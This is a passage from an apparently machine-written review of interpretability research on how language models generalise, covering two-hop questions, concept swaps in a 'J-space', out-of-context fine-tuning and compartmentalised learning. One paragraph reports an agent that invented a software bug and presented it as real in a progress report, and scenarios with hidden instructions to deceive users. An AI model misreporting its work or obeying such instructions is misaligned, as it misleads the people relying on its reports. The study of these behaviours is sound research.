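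A control that misses the shortcuts the model actually uses is a worse problem. The full question contains the words "author" and "born", which could prompt a better guess than the title alone. If such guesses were right 30 per cent of the time, the corrected rate would fall to 14 per cent. The formula also fails if a shortcut sometimes overrides a correct combination, because the model then combines more often than its answers indicate.

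A test with only 150 questions also has a sampling error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Failures that have another cause

A low score can also understate a model's ability if only a plain prompt is tried. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Opus 4, when it had to reply at once, answered 17 per cent of two-hop questions correctly with a plain prompt and 31 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The added numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more token positions at which to compute. Gemini 3 Pro went from 46 to 60 per cent, although there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. On a related task, adding two recalled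 numbers, Opus 4.5 rose from 64.7 to 84.7 per cent when the prompt repeated the question five times.

The required form of the answer can cause failures too. Bean and colleagues note that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks demand structured formats, which can themselves be difficult for a model. A model may also misunderstand what the question is asking for. Three comparisons help to separate these causes from a failure to combine:

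- Single-fact questions in the same wording and answer format. If the model fails these, the trouble lies in the format or the facts.
- The same two-hop question with both facts in the prompt. Success means that the model understands the question and can join facts it has just read.
- The same question with permission to reason in writing. Success means that the model knows which facts to join, and has difficulty only when it can't write down the middle term.

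Balesni and colleagues ran the first and third of these comparisons. Their models did well on both but scored at chance when they had to answer the test questions directly. The models could answer directly when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. This makes the prompt and the answer format unlikely causes of the failure, and suggests that it came from how the models had learned the facts.

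*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check, using a test that puts all the necessary facts in the prompt. Seven short sentences give three people's birth years, match three other people to them by birth year, and ask for a birth year. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Changing the wording, answer format or subject made no real difference, and the test followed a one-hop version in the same setting, so the extra step seems to cause the difficulty. But these models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

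### From right answers to representations

Once the questions are sound, the next step is to look for a representation of the middle term. Finding a pattern is not enough evidence, because the same pattern might appear in a model without the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), which studies models trained to reason in their activations instead of in words, therefore looks for the same patterns in two versions of the older model GPT-2 that never had this training.

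A model may also find the middle term without using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which models retrieved the right middle term but their later layers often did not use it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the description increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, and whether increasing that recall made the model rely more on its knowledge of his mother. The evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second, so a study that looked only for Stevie Wonder in the activations would have found improvement with size and missed the lack of improvement in the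 second hop.

For the Maro question, a causal intervention would replace the representation of Maro with that of an author born in Kenya, and the answer should change to "Kenya". Swap experiments like this are among the main evidence for the view that models rely on shared representations.

Even a clean swap tests only one kind of question. To test for integration, we could make the same replacement and ask whether *The Ninth Ferry* and a second novel have the same author, which requires a comparison instead of a look-up. If both answers change as predicted, two operations draw on one representation. If only the birthplace changes, the representation may resemble Stich's stored rule of grammar, which serves only a few tasks. That conclusion holds only if the model can make the comparison when the prompt names both authors. Experiments on adaptive world modelling, in which a model must apply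 a representation it has already formed to a new task, test this last requirement.

### Whether different tests agree

All of this concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of what the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of benchmarks came with evidence that they were valid measures. They judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but think that claims about logical reasoning in general need more justification. Similarly, a benchmark can accurately measure how often a model answers two-hop questions without being a good measure of integration.

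*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic checks. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate. Discriminant validity means that those tests can be distinguished from tests of other abilities. If two-hop questions and comparison questions both measure integration, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a test of plain factual recall.

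Agreement of this kind is easy to overrate because newer and larger models tend to improve on most tests at once. Scores on two unrelated tests will therefore rise together in any sample that mixes old and new models. It would be more informative to compare models with similar factual recall and see whether those better at two-hop questions are also better at comparisons.

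## The view that models generalise through shared representations

The first of the three views is that language models handle new inputs because many of their operations draw on the same representations. Suppose there are 30 ways for a text to refer to France, such as "the country whose capital is Paris" or "the country between Spain and Belgium", and 20 questions to ask about it, such as what its language or currency is. A model with a separate mechanism for each combination would need 600 mechanisms. A model that first forms a representation of France and then applies the relevant operation needs 30 mechanisms to form the representation and 20 to read it. It can also handle combinations that never occurred in training, because any description works with any question.

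Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defend a version of this view in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They argue that a common format is useful to a network because one part can write an intermediate result once and many others can read it. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. On that theory, specialised processes in the brain work largely in isolation, and information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The theory is also an account of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

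This view can be tested by changing a representation inside the model. If many operations use that representation, all their results should change accordingly. For example, replacing the representation of France with that of China should change the model's answer for the capital from Paris to Beijing and for the continent from Europe to Asia. If the model instead had 600 separate mechanisms, no single change would have all these effects.

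### Finding the concepts a model could put into words

Researchers have to find a representation before they can change it. Gurnee and colleagues use a method called the Jacobian lens to look for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

Take the stream h at layer ℓ and token position t. If we nudge it slightly, the final-layer stream also changes, both at that position and at later positions t′. For a small nudge the relation is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. In a single text, this matrix mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with whatever use it is making of the concept there. The researchers therefore average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts:

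J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], over t, t′ ≥ t and texts

To read an activation, they apply this average matrix and then the model's own last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the fixed matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly. This works well in late layers but often gives unreadable lists in earlier ones.

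In the middle layers, the list often includes words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, it includes "spider" for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When Opus 4.5, one of the larger Claude models, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 some layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

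Usually only about 25 of these directions are active at once. The J-space is the set of all activations formed by adding together a small number of them, typically no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. The J-space component never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations, and it carries readable content only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers.

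A swap exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Let the matrix V have the directions for "spider" and "ant" as its two columns, and let c = V†h be the amounts of each in the activation h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The new activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two amounts. If h contains 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant" (again, invented numbers), the swap subtracts 0.8 of the first direction and adds 0.8 of the second. The rest of the network then runs as usual. In the real experiment, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

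### Swapping the middle term

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the unstated middle term with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the right answer for the new middle term became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and in 70 per cent on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures measure how often the swap succeeded, not how accurately the models answer two-hop questions.

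Swapping the middle term (the animal) took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer (the number of legs). This fits a model that first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Swaps also worked when the intermediate step was less obvious. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the list contained the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". In another test, the model was completing a rhyming couplet, and the list already contained "fight" as the planned rhyme. Swapping it for "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

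The lens picks out directions because they affect the model's output, so it is no surprise that changing them changes the answer when the model's task is to name the concept that the researchers swapped. This explains the spider result less well, because the lens selected that direction for its effect on the word "spider", but the swap changed a numerical answer.

The researchers also built a representation of each middle term without the lens, by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied the term in different ways and subtracting the average for all the middle terms. They split each result into its J-space component, which held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, against 28 per cent for the much larger remainders.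 When they swapped the remainders but held the J-space amounts for the middle term at their original values, the rate fell to 6 per cent. The remainder therefore seems to affect the answer mostly by causing later layers to rebuild the concept inside the J-space.

### One change, several answers

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a representation serves more than one kind of question by making the same change in different prompts. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt.

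The full experiment covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four kinds of question for each. Four items per category give 12 ordered pairs to swap, so there were 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, or 40 per cent. When the researchers doubled the amounts they subtracted and added, the number rose to 101, or 53 per cent.

The successes are good evidence for the view. The same edit produced different answers to different questions, each correct for the new concept, which is hard to explain unless the operations that produce those answers use a common representation. This result comes close to the last of the six findings needed for a test of integration, that one representation serves more than one operation.

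Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space before the change. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, which would be a real exception to the view, or that it may have a shared representation of each number that the lens doesn't capture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it supports the view for some concepts and leaves it open for others.

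Models have seen countless sentences about the capital of France, so the experiment shows only that familiar questions share a representation. Even with a perfect score, we would still have to infer that the same sharing helps with unfamiliar ones.

The model's weights give some independent support. In the middle layers, an MLP amplifies J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small set of attention heads also copies J-space content from one token position to another. To test these heads, the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. Switching off the top 1 per cent of these heads reduced the rate at which the model named the right concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

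### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

If models generalised only through shared representations, swapping a concept's representation for another would affect any task that involves the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but not named. They swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another, but only at the tokens of the question. The results below are for a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French".

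| What the prompt asks for | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| A famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| The word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| The currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| A continuation of the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

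The pattern was nearly the same across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but it had an effect only in tasks that required the model to name the language or reason from it. The representation was therefore deployable for those tasks and inert for the others.

The model can presumably continue in Spanish by using the Spanish words of the passage, where the researchers made no swap, so it is harder to conclude that continuation never uses the J-space. A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers made the swap at every position. The model read passages with lines of a fixed width, and the researchers swapped numbers so that a count in the forties became one in the sixties. When asked about the width of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46, and it gave the first letter of the width as S instead of F. When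 it only had to continue the passage, it broke the lines in the same place as before, and no numbers appeared in the lens. So the model must also hold the width in some form outside the J-space, and it seems to bring the number into the J-space when it needs the number to answer a question.

The researchers then removed much of the J-space at once. At each position, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was likely to produce next. They tested the effect on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest deletion barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell nearly to zero, and Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the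 model could write out its working, perhaps because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

These results fit a division between flexible tasks, which need the shared representations, and automatic ones, which don't. But the division is hard to pin down. The model also did worse on trivia questions when it had to produce the answer itself, though many of them need only a single recalled fact, while its performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions did not suffer. Some tasks may simply be harder, and so more easily disrupted by any damage. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space. But then the claim that flexible tasks need it would be true by definition. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which kind a new task will be.

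These experiments therefore support only a narrower version of the original view. Much competent behaviour, including writing fluent Spanish, does not seem to depend on the shared format. The case for the view is strongest when a model has to infer a concept and then use it in a new way.

### What the lens leaves out

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues expect that this explains some of the failed swaps, and they describe a first attempt to extend the method to phrases. This limit helps their view, since the true rate of sharing may be higher than the experiments found. But it also makes a failed swap weak evidence either way, and we would need a better lens to settle the question.

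A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we cannot tell from the list that the spider has eight legs. This is a serious omission for integration, because a model that combines facts has to keep track of which property belongs to which thing. In some places the lists make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers do not know whether the lens fails in the early layers or those layers contain nothing for it to find.

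Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of a few of its own Claude models. Anthropic does not publish their weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the swaps on them, although lens readings for some open models are available online. Gurnee and colleagues cite two other studies that are consistent with this view. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the middle term of two-hop questions in the middle layers, and redirected the answers by changing that term. Wendler and colleagues found English-like intermediate steps in models processing other languages. Neither study tests the broader claim that one representation serves many operations.

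### Learning from one task and answering in another

The experiments with swaps mostly concern concepts that the models had learned long before they were tested. Older work taught models something new in one narrow task and then tested them on it in very different ones. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, on documents that each gave a small clue to a hidden fact. No document stated the fact, and the test prompts contained no clues.

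In the best-known task, the model had to work out the identity of a hidden city. The training documents gave distances and directions between known cities and a codenamed one, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not identify Paris from nearby cities, and the researchers added noise to the distances. They used five hidden cities with 5,045 training examples each, and repeated the training on ten copies of GPT-3.5. They then asked the models to name the city and its country, and to say what people commonly eat there. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers compared the probability of the right answer with its probability when the prompt asked about a different codename.

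The models beat this baseline consistently, though they were far from perfect. Their average error on distances to faraway cities was 283 kilometres, and they did worse on nearby cities, a range that the training data had left out. The other four tasks were:

- *Coins*: predict single flips of biased coins, then state the probability of heads. This requires averaging over more than 100 examples.
- *Functions*: predict the outputs of 19 functions with random names, then write down a definition. Models could define and invert simple functions such as x + 14 and 3x + 2, but failed to learn some others.
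- *Mixture of functions*: predict outputs when one of two unnamed functions is at work, then identify the two functions. Performance was poor, though above the baseline on multiple-choice questions.
- *Parity*: predict whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even, then state the value of each.

The models exceeded the baselines across the five tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers tested both. When GPT-3.5 received up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead of being trained on them, and could not write out its reasoning, it did worse on every task and essentially failed on *Locations*, *Coins* and *Parity*. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably worked out the hidden facts during training rather than reconstructing them from remembered examples during the test. If so, they resemble Joined more than Stepwise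 in the earlier invented example.

The difference between the training and the test is the important point for the view that models share representations. A list of distances doesn't teach a model to answer questions about food. The natural explanation is that training linked the codename to the model's existing representation of Paris, which the model could already use to answer such questions.

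Treutlein and colleagues suggested on the Alignment Forum that the models had learned such a representation for each codename. A commenter argued that this made the results unsurprising. In the commenter's view, a model can discuss the function x − 176 even if it has never seen it, so fine-tuning only has to connect the name "f" to that idea, and the model already has the other abilities it needs. The commenter doubted that this should be called "reasoning". One of the researchers replied that models learned to predict the training data much more reliably than they learned to state the hidden fact.

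A quick analysis in the same discussion found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well each model predicted a function's outputs on unfamiliar inputs and how well it wrote down the function's definition. We might expect a stronger correlation if both tasks used the same representation of the function. However, the models' errors on unfamiliar inputs often looked like slips in calculation, and such noise would weaken the correlation even if the representation was shared.

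### One vector in place of a chain of reasoning

A year later, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues examined what this kind of fine-tuning changes inside a model. They repeated some of the tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. They also used a task in which a model learns to choose consistently between risky and safe options, and must then describe its own attitude to risk. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, and got their best results by adding these to a single layer.

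They then recorded what the additional weights contributed to the activations in two texts, a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions lay almost entirely along one direction, so fine-tuning had in effect taught the model to add a single vector. They also trained such a vector from scratch, without fine-tuning, and it did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks where LoRA had worked. For the hidden cities and functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. A later study, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), uses both extracted and trained vectors to try to reproduce behaviour that a model acquired through fine-tuning.

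This result is consistent with shared representations, though it makes it less likely that the model works through the clues and draws conclusions about geography. A single vector can only have such varied effects if the rest of the network can use it. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the original model already represents the relevant concept, that many of its circuits use this representation, and that both training methods find a vector that pushes the activations towards it. On this account, fine-tuning adds very little, and the generalisation comes from what the model had already learned.

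Their other results weaken the case for the hypothesis. For a hidden city, the obvious vector to add is the difference between the activations for "London" and those for the codename. That vector also works in early layers, but the trained vectors hardly resemble it, and training from different random starting points produces different vectors. These could still lead to the same representation a few layers later, but nobody has shown that here. The researchers could interpret some of the vectors for risk and safety, whose high-ranking words included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the unrelated "clarinet". Extracted vectors for the other tasks did not appear interpretable.

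Fine-tuning does not always produce this kind of generalisation. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer instead of one, the model learned almost nothing from the cities and functions tasks that it could use outside training. They suggest that the single-layer version does better because it is less prone to overfitting, or learning the details of the training examples at the expense of anything more general. Both versions also failed on a task in which a model behaves riskily only after a certain trigger and must then report that it has one. So the same training data can give a model knowledge that it can use in many operations or only in the original task, depending on how training changes the weights.

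Gurnee and colleagues add an experiment that connects this kind of learning to the J-space. They took records of Haiku 4.5 working on various tasks, cut them off midway and added a question asking the model to reflect. They then trained the model to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They trained it only on the text of the reflections, not on the behaviour itself, and did not ask it to reflect during testing.

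One test used 27 records in which an agent had searched for software bugs, found none and invented one. The model had to write a progress report. On a scale where 0 means open admission and 1 means presenting the invention as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. The researchers then deleted 176 J-lens directions that had become more active, all for words related to ethics and reflection. The trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. In a second test, on scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive a user, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05 and the deletion raised it only to 0.23. So in the first test, content the model had learned for writing reflections affected a different task, writing progress reports, almost entirely through the J-space. Part of the improvement in the second test seems to have happened some other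 way.

### A rule that applies to every word

A shared representation can also form while a model reads a prompt. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, adapted a task from research on the human brain. Each trial presents one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and the correct response is "left" or "right". After 15 to 32 trials the correct response to every word flips without warning, and later it flips back. Somebody who understood that the flip affects every word could, after one unexpected result, respond correctly to words that had not yet appeared since the flip, while somebody who learned each word separately would have to relearn all four.

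Zeng and Wang tested 11 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the history of trials in the prompt. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after the surprise. Models met this standard in only 16.2 per cent of sessions, with larger models doing so more often. Humans showed inference more often, although the researchers had excluded 17 of the 58 people for poor overall performance.

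To test whether the model represented the current rule in the same way for different words, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two rules apart from the activations for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. The classifier was right 85.0 per cent of the time in sessions with inference and 75.4 per cent in sessions without. A similar test of whether the model represented each word in the same way under both rules scored about 99 per cent in both kinds of session. The successful sessions therefore differed in having a more general representation of the rule, mainly in the higher layers. The difference is modest, though, and the classifier also did well above chance in the failed sessions, so a partly shared representation of the rule is not enough for success.

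Zeng and Wang went beyond this correlation with two interventions. In one, they fine-tuned the models to predict responses and rewards in sessions with other made-up words. The share of sessions with inference rose to 76.1 per cent, and the representation of the rule became more consistent across conditions. In the other, they trained the models only to make certain differences between activations point in the same direction, not to predict anything. For instance, a change of rule was meant to shift the activations in the same way whatever the response and reward. Inference rose to 43.2 per cent of sessions. The improvement was largest when they applied the constraint to the higher layers and too small to be statistically reliable when they applied it only to the lower ones.

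The second intervention seems to show that a more shared representation causes better inference. But to apply the constraint, the researchers had to sort the activations by the true rule, the correct response and the reward, using sequences from the same task. The training therefore gave the models information about the task as well as a constraint on how to represent it. Training with the same labels but a different geometric target would help separate the two effects.

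A model could also succeed at the task in a simpler way. The prompt contains the earlier trials, so the model could find a stretch in which the word that caused the surprise had the same correct response as it does now, and copy the responses to the other words from there. It would then respond correctly after one surprise without representing the rule as something that applies to every word.

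## The view that models generalise through many separate mechanisms

On the second view, a language model handles new inputs because it has many separate mechanisms, each good for a limited range of cases, which together cover most of what people ask. The 600 mechanisms for questions about France would be wasteful, but that may not matter in a network with billions of weights. Training rewards correct predictions of the next token and gives no direct reward for storing something once instead of 20 times, so a model will merge its copies only if that is an easy way to improve its predictions. A separate mechanism can also do more than recall a memorised answer. The invented model Surname was right about 200 people whose countries were never stated in its training data, and a model with a few thousand such mechanisms might do well on most benchmarks.

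The two views lead to different predictions about learning. If several tasks share a representation, what a model learns from one should help with the others, whereas a model with a separate mechanism for each task has to learn the same content again from each task's own examples.

### Learning the same language several times

Howe and Wingate (2026) measured this kind of repeated learning in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They call it compartmentalisation when a model treats c presentations of the same content as partly or completely distinct, and so may need up to c representations of that content. A fact stated in both English and Swahili has two presentations, as does a function written in both Python and Haskell.

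Real languages overlap in words and structure, which makes it hard to tell how much a model shares between them. The researchers therefore created an artificial case with no overlap at all. They copied a vocabulary of V tokens c times and gave token t in copy j the number

jV + t, with j = 0, 1, …, c − 1

Their vocabulary has 16,384 tokens, so a word that is token 500 in the first copy is token 16,884 in the second. They then encoded equal shares of ordinary web text in each copy. The patterns are identical in every copy, but the model starts with no information that tokens 500 and 16,884 are the same word. An ideal learner would notice the match and learn English once instead of separately for each copy.

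They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on roughly 131 billion tokens, and tested them on text they had not seen. The score is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The cost of having c copies is then

slowdown(L) = (steps to reach loss L with c copies) / (steps to reach loss L with one copy)

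A model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 with eight copies as with one. The slowdown may have been less than eightfold because the copies shared something, or only because a model given an eighth of the text per step needs fewer than eight times as many steps.

The models with more copies also ended up with a higher loss, however long they trained. At one of the smaller sizes (14.7 million parameters), the final loss was 3.932 with one copy, 0.154 higher with two and 0.310 higher with four. This means the typical probability of the right token was about 14 per cent lower with two copies and 27 per cent lower with four. The models seem to have run out of capacity because they stored the same structure repeatedly. In a control, the second copy contained random tokens instead of English or Russian text, and the model learned English as efficiently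 as it did with no second copy. This supports the explanation that the structure in the text, rather than the amount of text, used up the capacity.

All of these models generalise, since the researchers scored them on unseen text in every copy. They apparently do so with largely parallel sets of representations, as we would expect on the second view.

The researchers found two ways to avoid this outcome. When they started every copy of a word with the same initial vector and let the vectors change independently, the model did as well as one with a single copy. They also trained a model on one copy, duplicated its word vectors and reached the single-copy level in every copy with 2 per cent more training. So the network can hold a shared solution, but ordinary training from a random start did not produce it.

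### Why practice at translation can fail

To show models that the copies correspond, Howe and Wingate turned part of the training data into translation pairs, in which a passage appears in one copy and then again in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly within about 60,000 of the million training steps. But for most numbers of copies, the translation pairs did not reduce the harm from compartmentalisation, and they often slightly increased the loss.

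Howe and Wingate have not identified the cause, but it may lie in the task. Every token has exactly one counterpart in each other copy, so a model can translate by copying the first passage and replacing each token with its counterpart. This requires a table of correspondences and a way to copy, but no change to the representations the model uses to predict ordinary text in each copy. If models do translate this way, the translation skill would be one more separate mechanism.

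With eight copies, the result changed abruptly, in what the researchers call a phase transition. In the model with about 1 billion parameters, when translation pairs made up a quarter of the data or less, the extra loss stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. When they made up half or more, it fell to between 0.19 and 0.24. With two copies, adding pairs only raised the extra loss, from 0.15 to 0.24. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, when pairs made up three-quarters of the data, stronger weight decay (a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero) produced the transition with only six copies but had no effect with five.

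The researchers also tried rewarding the model directly for giving the same passage similar middle-layer activations in two different copies. This worked better, but again only with many copies.

| Copies | Extra loss without the reward | Extra loss with it | Share of the cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | None |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

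With two copies, the reward did help when each step compared the matching passages with 16 times as many non-matching ones, but it still removed only about 43 per cent of the penalty. Perhaps a model merges its copies only when the penalty for keeping them apart is large enough. If so, merging may be least likely for ordinary text in two or three presentations.

### Two languages, two formats and larger models

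On real data, Howe and Wingate compared models of 87 to 620 million parameters trained on Wikipedia in three ways: on English alone, on English and Chinese with an ordinary shared vocabulary, and on both with separate vocabularies, which prevents sharing. The models with a shared vocabulary performed much more like those with separate vocabularies than like those trained on English alone, so they seem to have shared little between the languages. But training was short, especially for the larger models, and Howe and Wingate do not claim that the pattern continues at greater scale.

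In another experiment, a model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 fictional people from short biographies, from questions and answers, or from both. After training on biographies alone, it recalled 83.8 per cent of the facts when continuing a biography. After training on both formats, it recalled 51.5 per cent if the formats had separate vocabularies and 18.8 per cent if they shared one, though it answered nearly all the questions correctly in both cases. So for most facts, the model with a shared vocabulary could answer the question but could not complete the corresponding sentence of a biography. The researchers chose the number of people to strain a model of this size, which makes competition between formats more likely than in a model with spare capacity.

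The main objection is that results from small models may not hold for large ones. The cloned vocabulary also removes every clue that real text provides, such as names and numerals that look the same in two languages, and nearly all the results come from single training runs. English words appear in Claude's J-space while it answers in Chinese, which suggests that large models do share some concepts across languages.

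Howe and Wingate cite several findings that suggest large models are also compartmentalised. Goldman and colleagues found that when Wikipedia gives a fact in only one language, frontier models that don't reason first consistently fail to recall it in another. Calderon and colleagues found that such models can recite many facts in a passage that resembles Wikipedia but not in answer to a question. Howe and Wingate also mention the reversal curse, a failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". We would expect such failures from compartmentalised learning, but they could have other causes, and nobody has shown that large models store these facts twice. It therefore seems plausible that large models are compartmentalised to some degree, but the near-total separation in the small models may be peculiar to them.

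### Fetching a feature when a question asks for it

A model could also store different facts about a single thing separately. Suppose a prompt describes a small orange table and a big green phone, then asks for the colour of the phone. A model might combine "phone", "green" and "big" into one representation at some token position and read the colour from that. Or it might leave each feature where it occurred in the text and retrieve only the colour.

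*Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations*, from 2025, tests these possibilities with causal mediation analysis, also called activation patching. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a component as sufficient if patching in its activation from a correct run corrects a wrong one, and necessary if corrupting its activation ruins a correct run. In the object task, the researchers found a small set of attention heads in the upper layers that search for the feature in the question and copy it. These heads were sufficient and necessary for the task, so the model did not appear to rely on a joint representation of each object.

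*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) says that the features in a joint representation of an object would have to act as a unit, so that if the representation disappeared, all the features would go with it. The fetching heads work without such a representation. We could presumably change "green" to "red" at its own position and leave "big" as it was. The mechanism still generalises, because heads that can find a colour for a phone can also find one for a ladder, even when the ladder has a combination of colour and size that never occurred in training.

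However, a head that fetches colours has to pick the phone's colour and not the table's, so something in the model must link the features of each object. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) compares three possible ways to do this. A model could use position, fetching the second colour because the phone is the second object. It could look for the group of words that contains "phone". Or it could follow a pointer that leads directly to the word "green". *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports earlier findings that language models use indices that work like labels and do not depend on what the features are. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues) studies the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories in which two characters each change the state of an object. The model links character, object and state, and looks this information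 up when the task requires it.

Someone who holds the first view can reasonably call this integration, because fetching on demand resembles the flexible retrieval account of human memory, which counts as integration under the definition used here. The object study therefore rules out one kind of integration, a joined record of each object, for one task. To test for a wider kind, we would have to ask different questions about the same prompt, such as which object is green or whether two objects have the same colour. The case for separate mechanisms would be much weaker if the same links between features served all of these questions, and stronger if each question needed its own heads and links.

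People, too, store some features of an object separately. Li, Fukuda and Barense (2022) found that people can remember individual features more precisely than their combination. They conclude that human memory holds both independent and integrated features.

### New words by analogy to old ones

Generalisation can also work without a general rule. English speakers turn "available" into "availability" and "selfish" into "selfishness". They might apply a rule, such as "add -ness after -ish", or compare the word with similar words they remember. For regular endings, both methods give the same answer, so a model's success on them doesn't show which one it uses.

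Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, therefore included the endings -ive and -ous, which take either form. They invented 200 adjectives, 50 for each of four endings, and checked that none occurred in the training data of GPT-J, an older open model whose training text is public. They then fitted two simple models to the same data. One infers rules and applies the most reliable rule that matches the new word. The other stores examples and compares totals:

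S(-ity) = Σ nᵢ · sim(x, i), over stored adjectives i that take -ity

Here x is the new adjective and sim(x, i) is its similarity to the stored adjective i. The model computes S(-ness) in the same way and chooses the ending with the larger total. In one version nᵢ is 1 for every word, and in the other it is the number of times the word occurs in the training text. The rule model also has both versions. The table gives the percentage of choices on which each version matched GPT-J's.

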